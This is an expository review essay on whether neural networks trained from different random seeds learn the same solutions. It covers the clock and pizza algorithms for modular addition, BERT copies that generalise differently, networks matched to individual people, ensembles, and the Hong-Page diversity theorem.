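A list of distances does not show how a network computes its answers, but on a small enough task researchers can work out the whole procedure and check whether every seed leads to it. A common task is *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1 because the count starts again after 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the numbers 0 to 58, so the count returns to 0 after 58. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to each of the 59 possible answers.

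Many trained networks place the numbers around a circle, with a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/59. The whole number k determines how far round the circle each number is from the next. Earlier research by Nanda and colleagues had described a procedure that adds the two angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*:

1. Look up the positions of the two numbers, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
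2. Multiply coordinates to find the position of the total: cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

Step 2 requires the network to multiply one input by the other, which layers of simple units do not do easily. Zhong and colleagues found a second procedure that avoids it, the *pizza*. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which is

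cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the total, so all pairs with the same total have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1, of 11 and 2, and of 10 and 3 all lie on a line 15 degrees clockwise from vertical. The network only has to work out which line, or which thin slice of the pizza, the midpoint is in. Absolute values are enough for this, and ReLU units compute those easily. The resulting score for each answer c is

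|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the signal fade when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their totals differ. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got only 33 per cent of sums right, compared with 100 per cent when it had all its circles.

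The extra factor also lets researchers tell the procedures apart. In the network just described, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each main circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

A network's design mainly determined which procedure it appeared to use. Transformers have a mechanism called *attention*, which weights each part of the input according to the other parts and can therefore multiply inputs together. Zhong and colleagues varied its strength from none to full. Networks with weak attention used the pizza and those with strong attention used the clock, with a sharp change in between. The change came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on new sums used circles. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated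 curves. These runs varied in width and attention as well as in their random start, so the figure does not measure the effect of the random start alone.

### One procedure or two?

Two later studies from an overlapping group of researchers deny that the clock and the pizza are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, took all the hidden units that use the same circle and examined the shape that their combined activity forms over all pairs of inputs. Before the squashing function, each unit's total is close to

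cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants that the unit has learned. If φ equals ψ in every unit, the activity forms a flat disc, the same one that the pizza's midpoints fill. If the two constants vary independently, it forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and the disc is a flattened torus. Neither case gives the circle that the clock procedure requires.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then looked at trained networks, including the clock and pizza networks Zhong's team had published. Both formed the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Across more than 700 networks, those with full attention and those with none learned very similar constants. The torus appeared only in a simpler design that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding their positions together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock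 is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

Their evidence is strong for the layer they examined, but the two kinds of network could share a shape in that layer and still use it differently. The output scores of Zhong's pizza network depended much more on the gap between a and b than the clock network's did. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean less dependence, the pizza network measured 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

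McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, make the case at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. On their account, the networks do something similar but less exact. Each unit responds to a range of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the correct answer is in the right range on every circle. The number of circles a network needs grows only logarithmically with the number of possible answers.

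Described this way, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one method, much as two programmers can write the same search algorithm with different data structures. Whether two networks "do the same thing" then depends on how detailed the description is.

The seed still affects which circles a network uses. There are 29 different circles for 59 numbers, so a network that uses five of them could have any of 118,755 sets. This difference alone can prevent RSA from detecting a shared procedure. If two networks each place the 59 numbers on a single circle, with different values of k, the squared distances between numbers in one network are almost uncorrelated with those in the other (about −0.04). Yet renumbering the inputs turns one circle into the other and preserves the rules of addition, so this is another case where a symmetry of the task changes the distances.

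### Shuffling five objects

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks in which two operations combine to make a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied seven of these tasks. Their main example was shuffling five objects. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle, which the network has to identify.

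According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks solve this with matrices. One can assign a matrix M to every shuffle in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network looks up M(a) and M(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

trace of M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is correct. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure becomes the clock.

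Several sets of matrices have this property. The smallest consists of single numbers, +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. A network using only this set can rule out half of the answers but cannot pick one. The other sets contain matrices with four, five or six rows. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed and recorded which sets each had learned. The networks learned the single-number set and one of the four-row sets most often. They learned another four-row set and both five-row sets less often, and none learned the six-row set. Most networks learned two sets, but some learned more.

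Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea that networks converge. In the strong version, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same internal parts. In the weak version, networks follow the same principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary parts. The researchers take their results as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. They had expected networks to learn the simplest matrices that would work, but found only a rough tendency to do so.

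Even the weak version depends on describing the procedure correctly. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different procedure, based on sorting the shuffles into sets called cosets. McCracken and colleagues think their own more abstract account is also consistent with that finding.

### Features in language models

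Large language models are too complicated to take apart in this way. Researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, correspond to something people can recognise, such as a topic or grammatical form. If the features are the model's real building blocks, different training runs of the autoencoder should find the same ones.

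In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. About 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. The language model was the same every time, so the differences came entirely from the extraction method. A feature found in one language model but not in another is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, unless researchers also know how often that feature reappears when they repeat the extraction on a single model.

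### What makes separately trained networks agree

Research on recurrent networks has gone furthest in explaining when random seeds matter. Neuroscientists use these networks to model tasks that unfold over time, and often analyse only one trained network. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) questions this practice. It reports that the solutions to each task fell into a handful of types, and it traces the type of solution to the initial connections in a two-neuron network.

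Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks in groups of 50. At each moment t, the hidden activity h depends on the previous activity and the current input x:

hₜ = tanh(Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ + b)

Huang and Rajan trained networks on four tasks: storing a pattern of switches, comparing two values separated by a delay, producing a steady rhythm, and tracking position from one's own movements. They trained every network on a given task to about the same loss, then measured how much the 50 networks in a group differed in their weights, ignoring the order of the units, and in their dynamics, the way hidden activity develops over time. They also tested behaviour on sequences twice as long as any in training.

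| Change | Weights | Dynamics | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less alike | More alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring fewer or simpler connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

A harder task can be solved in fewer ways, so the networks' dynamics have less room to vary. Huang and Rajan made tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay, or giving the network a second thing to track. But the weights of different networks ended up further apart. One reason Huang and Rajan give is that harder tasks force networks to change more during training, so networks with different starting points can end up further from each other.

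*Feature learning* refers to this reshaping of the hidden activity. A network can instead learn "lazily", leaving its initial random features almost unchanged and adjusting how it combines them. To separate the effect of feature learning from that of task difficulty, Huang and Rajan divided the network's output by a constant. A larger constant forces the hidden activity to change more to produce the same output. Lazy networks kept more of their random start, so their dynamics varied more from seed to seed. Networks with strong feature learning had more similar dynamics but behaved less alike on the longer sequences. Huang and Rajan suspect that these networks had fitted the training task too closely.

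The results for width match those from image networks, where wider networks also learned more similar representations. Widening a network normally makes its learning lazier, which would make representations less similar, so Huang and Rajan held the strength of feature learning constant. The penalties on connections increased similarity, as dropout did for Mehrer and colleagues, probably because both limit what a network can do beyond the needs of the task. Networks with different seeds are therefore most likely to learn similar representations when they are wide, the task is demanding and has real regularities to find, and training discourages anything unnecessary. They are most likely to differ in details that the task leaves open, such as the arrangement of images within a category.

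Some parts of a solution can also be more constrained than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks that learned to switch between fast and slow rhythms developed several different internal structures, but in most runs the units that produced the slow rhythm remained relatively independent of the rest.

Networks with different random starts may agree because they share a training method and its preferences, even if other good solutions exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tested this by training networks one after another and penalising each new one for activity that a weighted sum of earlier networks' activity could predict. This found solutions that ordinary training had missed. Ordinary networks tended to hold a memory as a steady or slowly changing pattern, whereas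 the new ones held it in activity that kept changing. The new solutions did better in some difficult conditions outside the training data.

The two skull-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues compared are a more extreme case, because evolutionary search found an orderly solution and gradient descent found a tangled one. Kumar and colleagues suspect that tangled representations make a network worse at handling new cases and at learning new things. If gradient descent usually produces tangled representations, rerunning it with other seeds would usually produce them again, and a researcher who compared only those networks could miss the orderly solution.

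## Do equally accurate networks behave differently, and do they differ as people do?

Equally accurate networks can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, as networks A and B did, and as Huang and Rajan's recurrent networks did on longer sequences. They can also differ on ordinary test questions, because networks with the same score can get different questions wrong.

Suppose two networks each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They might miss the same 20 questions, or they might miss 20 each with none in common. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so they would match on 68 by luck. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

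κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two learners agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If the two networks match on 84 of 100 questions, rather than the 68 expected by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took 100 copies of a BERT model that had already learned from a large body of text and trained each to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer.

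Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new sentences of the same kind. Two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. All 100 copies were right about 6,526 of the 9,815 sentence pairs and wrong about another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences that expose a shortcut, the rule that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. The rule fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19. Guessing would score 50, so most copies were following the shortcut, and even the best was only modestly better than guessing at identifying who did what to whom.

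The researchers conjectured that the loss landscape has many local minima that are equally easy to reach, so which one a run finds depends on chance. Juneja and colleagues later examined the same copies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that they found essentially the same two groups whether they sorted the copies by accuracy on the shortcut-exposing sentences or by mode connectivity. The copies that used syntax lay in one basin, and those that used the shortcut lay in another. The barrier between the basins therefore corresponds to an easily recognised difference in behaviour, though a curved path might still connect the two basins.

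Smaller gaps between seeds can be luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of the standard BERT on a different language task. The best 15 per cent of runs on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 per cent on another set. The standard deviation of error rates between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test, but an estimated 0.21 for an unlimited supply of questions, so most of the apparent spread came from the particular questions in the test. For a larger version of BERT the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. The 66-point range on the doctor-and-lawyer sentences is far too wide to be luck of this kind.

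### When every run fails and when only some do

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name in engineering, *underspecification*, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. This is the same idea as underdetermination, with an emphasis on what happens when people use the networks.

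To detect it, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the seed, then gave them *stress tests*. Some stress tests compare accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a changed source, such as photographs with added noise, or alter one input in a controlled way to see whether the answer changes. Networks with matching scores on ordinary tests varied in their stress-test results in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

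D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule scores best on the training data. In one case they cite, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks carried information about the diagnosis, so any network that did as well as possible on those data would use them, and every seed should show the same defect. But if several rules fit the data equally well, some seeds will find a good rule and others a bad one.

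McCoy's copies of BERT varied widely in accuracy when subject and object changed places, but none scored above 4 per cent on passives, where they had to recognise that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". Random starts can explain why the copies differed, but a failure they all share must come from something else they have in common, such as the data, the design or the earlier training.

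### Language models trained from scratch

The copies of BERT shared nearly all their starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined how much language models vary when they share none. It compared ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had its own random seed, which changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches.

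In 48 of the 50 runs, accuracy was close to that of other models of the same size, but individual answers were much less consistent. On two sets of science questions, kappa between runs settled at about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models spread their answers evenly, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs choose the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

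Agreement peaked early, at about 0.7 after a thousand training steps, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing, and then fell as they improved. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models at first all chose the same wrong default answers. The image networks that Mehrer and colleagues trained also had their most similar representations near the start. Agreement between two learners may therefore mean only that neither has learned much yet.

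Some of the later disagreement may be shallow, because when a small model assigns two answers almost equal probability, a tiny difference in its weights can change which one it gives. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical categories, topics and other linguistic information from the models' internal activity, and these worked about equally well across seeds. So the runs had similar information available even where their answers differed.

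The two exceptional runs, both of the largest model, failed when their loss suddenly spiked and their accuracy dropped. Their weight statistics had become abnormal long before then. These two runs resemble a learner in trouble, while the other 48 resemble learners who do equally well in different ways.

Disagreement on single questions can also come from noise or from a general habit of responding, and Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, show how to separate these. They asked ten openly available language models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how concrete each word is, and repeated every question five times. They treated each rating as a sum:

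rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" term covers differences in ratings shared by all the models, such as "explosion" being rated more exciting than "carpet". The "model" term covers a model's general habits, such as rating everything a little high. The combined term covers a model's tendency to consistently rate a particular word as, say, more exciting than the other models do, after allowing for those general habits. This combined term accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34 per cent for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's peculiarities on one scale were easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models.

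The ten models came from different companies and differed in design, size and training data, so the result does not measure the effect of the random seed. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the peculiarities would persist when the words appear in context. But their method sets a useful standard for claims about individuality, which should rest on differences that are repeatable and specific to particular items.

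### One network for each person

The most direct test of the analogy compares how much networks differ from one another with how much people do. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, used decisions from 36 people who sorted objects into 16 categories, 60 who identified digits from eight options, and 20 who judged which of two ways a striped patch was tilted.

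For each task, the researchers took several network designs and trained as many networks of each design as there were people. Networks of the same design differed only in their random starting weights and reached similar overall accuracy. The researchers then tested them on new images and recorded their accuracy, confidence, response time and any bias towards particular answers.

Measuring response time requires an unusual kind of network. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) point out in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* that a standard image network always gives the same answer to the same image and does the same amount of computation for easy and hard images. Their network, RTNet, stores each weight as a range of likely values. At every time step it draws a new set of weights, processes the image again, and adds the result to a running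 total for each answer. It responds when one total is high enough, so hard images usually take longer. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, members of the same laboratory trained 60 copies of RTNet from different random starts to allow for individual differences.

Fung and colleagues found that some networks, like some people, were reliably more accurate than others or had a consistent bias. They also correlated the networks' responses image by image. The average correlation between two networks ranged from 0.203 to 0.836, depending on what was compared, which means that two networks shared between about 4 and 70 per cent of the variation in their responses.

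The low end of that range is hard to interpret for networks whose responses are partly random. If a network's response times correlated at only 0.25 with its own on a second showing of the same images, a correlation of 0.203 with another network would be close to the highest possible. For a network with fixed responses, the same correlation would mean that the two networks really were very different.

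A follow-up, *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks*, matched networks with particular people. It used the responses of 60 people in a digit task and trained 60 networks of each of three designs. Some networks were consistently closer to certain people than to others. A network whose pattern of correct answers resembled a person's also tended to resemble that person in confidence and response time. These matches improved predictions of individual people's responses.

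With 60 networks to choose from, one will resemble any given person by luck. The agreement across measures and the better predictions are evidence that the matches were not just luck. However, the three measures are not independent. A digit that a learner finds hard will usually lower its accuracy and confidence and lengthen its response time, so a match on one measure makes a match on the others likely. The result supports the modest claim that random starts alone can produce networks whose patterns of difficulty resemble those of different people.

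### Other ways to make networks differ

Even if people differ from one another in the same ways networks do, the cause may not be anything like a random start. Suppose a network and a person both tend to confuse 3 with 8. The network does so because of its starting weights, since nothing else varied between the networks. The person might have poorer eyesight, have grown up with different handwriting, or have paid less attention to part of the image.

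*A neural network walks into a lab* (Ma and Peters, 2020) lists several ways to model individual differences with networks: changing the starting weights, the amount or order of experience, the learning schedule, the design, or what the network optimises. *Modeling Individual Differences in High-Level Visual Cognition Using DNNs*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, produced individual differences in a categorisation task by changing how the networks were trained. A fairer test of the analogy would create several groups of 60 networks, each group varying in only one of these ways, and compare how well each group reproduces the differences among the same 60 people.

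Even if one model clearly fits human judgements best, that result could be misleading. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. They then used each model to generate artificial judgements and fitted all 20 models to those. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated them.

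The task itself may cause some of the resemblance. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features* reports that simple networks reproduced a complicated pattern in people's judgements, even though the networks are very unlike brains. It suggests that some tasks have built-in constraints, so most systems that learn them will show the same pattern. Something similar could happen with individual differences. If a badly written digit can be read as either a 4 or a 9, any group of learners is likely to split over it, whatever made them different.

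Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026), in *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations*, apply a stricter standard, based on the distinction in personality research between a lasting *trait*, such as being anxious by nature, and a passing *state*, such as being nervous today. They argue that a difference between two networks should count as a trait only if it is larger than the difference that a trivial change to the input makes within one network.

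The researchers showed 19 image models many sets of photographs, then the same photographs with slight alterations of the kind used in training. The models' classification performance stayed above 95 per cent on the altered photographs. The researchers then measured how far the alterations shifted each model's representational geometry. The choice of model accounted for 96.5 per cent of the variation in the size of this shift, the choice of photographs for 1.3 per cent and the choice of alterations for 2.3 per cent.

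Peng and colleagues attribute the 96.5 per cent to architecture, meaning a network's design. The figure covers only how sensitive different designs are to small alterations, not all the differences between networks. It also can't be used to compare the effect of design with that of the random start, because this analysis did not vary the seed. The models differ in more than design, since one of them, CLIP, learned from images paired with captions instead of category labels.

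When the researchers compared the models with one another, most pairs, especially those with very different designs, had geometries that differed by more than the shift small alterations caused, so differences between designs usually pass the test. Differences between seeds would pass if, on the same photographs, two runs of one design differed more from each other than either run did from itself after a slight alteration.

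### Errors that networks share with each other but not with people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested whether networks as a group make the same mistakes as people. They compared people with 16 image networks of various designs, all trained on ImageNet, and included images chosen to be unlike ordinary photographs. They counted two observers as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong, then used kappa to calculate a measure they call *error consistency*.

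| Images | Error consistency between people | Error consistency between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with the texture of another object | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Line drawings | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Even networks with very different designs agreed with each other more than people did. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for objects with the wrong texture. On the objects with the wrong texture, CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.07 with people and 0.71 with a standard image network.

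Part of the gap between the two columns may have causes other than how uniform minds and networks are. The networks had all learned from the same photographs, whereas the people had seen different things all their lives. People also get tired and lose concentration, which adds errors that nobody else shares. The figure for people on ordinary photographs comes from only two observers.

Networks may vary more than people on some tasks and less on others. McCoy and colleagues contrast their 100 copies of BERT with children, who tend to arrive at similar rules of grammar despite hearing different sentences. They take the claim about children from the linguist Noam Chomsky and did not test it themselves. If it is right, networks vary more than people in the grammatical rules they learn, though they vary less in which odd pictures they get wrong.

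More recent work on monkeys also finds a gap between networks and brains. *Quantifying the similarity of neural representations using decision variable correlation* uses recordings from the brain's object-recognition area. A simple classifier turns the activity for each image into a score for one category against another, and the researchers correlate these scores between two monkeys, or between a monkey and a network. They correct for noise in the recordings, which would otherwise make the similarity look too low. The correlation was high between monkeys and generally lower between monkeys and networks.

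If the same holds for the digit task, the network that best matches a particular person may still be a poor match, because it is only the closest of 60 networks that all make mistakes unlike people's. The match may be better for digits than for line drawings or strange textures, since the networks in that experiment were trained on the task the people performed. One test would be whether a person's matched network predicts their errors better than another person does.

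## Is it useful for learners to settle on different solutions?

Two equally accurate networks that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone. Engineers use this by training several networks, called an *ensemble*, and combining their answers. Social scientists have made a similar case for varied groups of people. The gain depends on how the members' errors are related, and for numerical answers one can calculate it exactly.

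### Why an average can beat its members

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and three people guess 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, an average of 7. The average of their guesses is 11, which has a squared error of only 1. The missing 6 is the spread of the guesses: their squared distances from 11 are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the same sum works for any set of guesses:

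error of the average guess = average error of the members − average spread

This follows from splitting each member's error into two parts, the gap between the member's guess and the group's average and the gap between that average and the truth. Squaring the error and averaging over members gives the spread of the guesses, the group's squared error and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the gaps above and below the group's average cancel out.

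The spread is never negative, so the group is never worse than its average member, but it can be worse than its best member. If the true value is 10 and the guesses are 10, 11 and 15, the group's squared error is 4 and the first person's is 0.

Under the formula, more disagreement does not always reduce the group's error. Guesses of 5, 11 and 17 have a larger spread than the original three (24 instead of 6), but their average error is also larger (25 instead of 7), so the group's error is still 1. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) stresses that ability and diversity play unequal parts. A group whose members make no errors must be right, but a group with a large spread can be badly wrong. Guesses of 12, 15 and 18 have the same spread as the original three, but they are all too high, and the group's error is 25.

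Shared errors limit how much a group can gain by averaging its members' estimates. Suppose N learners have no tendency to guess high or low, and each has an expected squared error of 1. If the errors of any two learners have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error of the group's average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

| Correlation between errors | One learner | Five learners | A hundred learners |
|---|---|---|---|
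| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.901 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred learners are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

Disagreement is also useful as a warning, because one can measure it without knowing the right answer. The group's error can't be negative, so the members' average error is at least as large as their spread. Strong disagreement therefore guarantees that some members are badly wrong, though members who agree may be badly wrong too. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples for five networks. From 800 random inputs, they picked the one on which the networks disagreed most and added it to the training set with its correct answer. The networks learned a simple function with fewer errors this way than from examples chosen at random.

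### Different seeds or variations on one solution

Krogh and Vedelsby tried to make their networks disagree by training each on a slightly different set of examples, with mixed results. Later researchers found that changing the random start was often enough. Ensembles made this way did better in practice than Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible settings of the weights and have a stronger theoretical basis. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) argued that this is because the popular Bayesian methods tend to stay around one solution, where the networks make similar predictions, while different random starts lead to solutions that make different predictions. They supported this by comparing the networks' predictions as well as their positions in the landscape.

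The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still gives this explanation. It also says that an ensemble's computing requirements grow in proportion to its size, and that most users stop at about five networks because further ones add little. The table above shows the same diminishing returns when errors are correlated.

An ensemble works because its networks' outputs differ, not because there are barriers between their solutions. Network A and a copy with its hidden units swapped have a high barrier between them, but their outputs are identical, so averaging those outputs gains nothing. Solutions that are close together can also differ in useful ways. The specialists that Gan and Isola found around a large pretrained model all lay close to it, yet they did well when they voted, partly because the best were selected before the vote. Still, the advantage of separate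 seeds that Fort and colleagues found may matter less for large pretrained models.

Voting can't correct an error that most members share, and McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT shared some errors on ordinary sentence pairs. On the pairs that exposed the word-matching shortcut, the copies averaged 19 per cent accuracy. A majority vote could therefore be right on at most 38 per cent of those pairs, because at least half of the copies must be right for it to succeed. The vote would have hidden the few copies that had learned the better rule.

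### A relay between local optima

People often work together by improving one another's solutions instead of averaging guesses. Hong and Page (2004) modelled this as a relay in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Each solver improves a solution until its method finds nothing better, then hands it to the next. The group stops only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member. Higher values are better in this model, so the solvers climb instead of descending. The model is similar to Bengio's idea that culture is a shared search, but more formal.

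Romaniega gives a small example with four possible solutions and three solvers.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 ends at | Solver 2 ends at | Solver 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

From a, solver 1 reaches b and gets stuck. Solver 2 takes over and reaches c, and solver 1 can then finish at d. Solver 1 alone averages 0.75 over the four starting points, and the others average 0.69 each. Two copies of solver 1 still average 0.75, because they get stuck in the same places. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, so two weaker solvers beat two copies of the best one.

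Solvers 2 and 3 are equally good alone, but only solver 2 can help solver 1. Hong and Page conclude that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it.

Hong and Page tested the idea in a computer simulation with 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver was a list of three different step sizes. Solver (1, 4, 11), for example, checked 1, 4 and 11 points ahead in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to one. Hong and Page ranked every possible solver by the average value it reached, then compared a group of the best solvers with a group chosen at random.

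| Group size | Longest step allowed | Score of the best solvers | Score of random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers for a given landscape tended to use the same few steps, so they got stuck at the same points. They were also only slightly better than the others. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so the members of a random group were more varied and almost as able.

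Because these solvers use different methods, the model is closer to a team of people with different training than to a set of networks with different seeds, which share a method but start from different points.

### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which has four main conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and none can improve on its own result.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
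- For every solution except the best, at least one solver would change it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, at some group sizes, a group of randomly drawn solvers does better than an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger draw.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem is almost trivial. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will include the best solver more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of one solver, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers with just one of them, and an employer can't hire fifty copies of the same applicant. Hong and Page had acknowledged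 that the copies are identical because the set of solutions is finite, and said that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar.

Thompson also found a counterexample. If two solutions have equal value, a solver can swap one for the other without improving anything, and the whole group can fail. According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019), Page's 2015 reply showed that this problem is easy to fix, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points do little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

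The theorem does not explain the computer experiment, though, because its third condition almost always fails there. Every solver will get stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest is within its longest step, and with steps of up to 20 the chance that the highest is that close is about 1 per cent.

Thompson reproduced the experiment but credited its result to randomness. Groups built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random group. The score was flawed because it compares two lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different even though they use the same steps. Groups that Grim and colleagues built without randomness, to cover as many different steps as possible, did significantly better than random groups. This result is good evidence that variety caused the gain in the experiment, though the theorem gives little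 support for advice about hiring.

### When ability wins

Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won on 97.6 per cent of them. But success on such landscapes is mostly luck, because a solver's score on one doesn't predict its score on the next. The best solvers on one landscape are therefore hardly experts. Expertise should carry over to new cases, as when an expert on fuel efficiency can judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

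To make skill on one landscape carry over to others, the researchers smoothed the landscapes by giving random heights only to some points and joining them with straight lines. Once those points were more than about four apart on average, skill tended to carry over, and groups of the best solvers narrowly beat random groups. At an average spacing of six, the best group scored 0.760 and the random group 0.756. Random groups won again when solvers could take steps of roughly three times the spacing or more, because the best solvers then covered a smaller share of the possible methods. Reducing the group size improved the results of the best solvers relative to random groups.

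Romaniega changed several of the theorem's assumptions, including removing the unlimited copies, and derived the opposite result, that ability beats diversity. Romaniega reads the original theorem as requiring someone who can make progress where the others fail. In the four-solution example, a rule against copies would mean pairing solver 1 with one of the others, and solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d.

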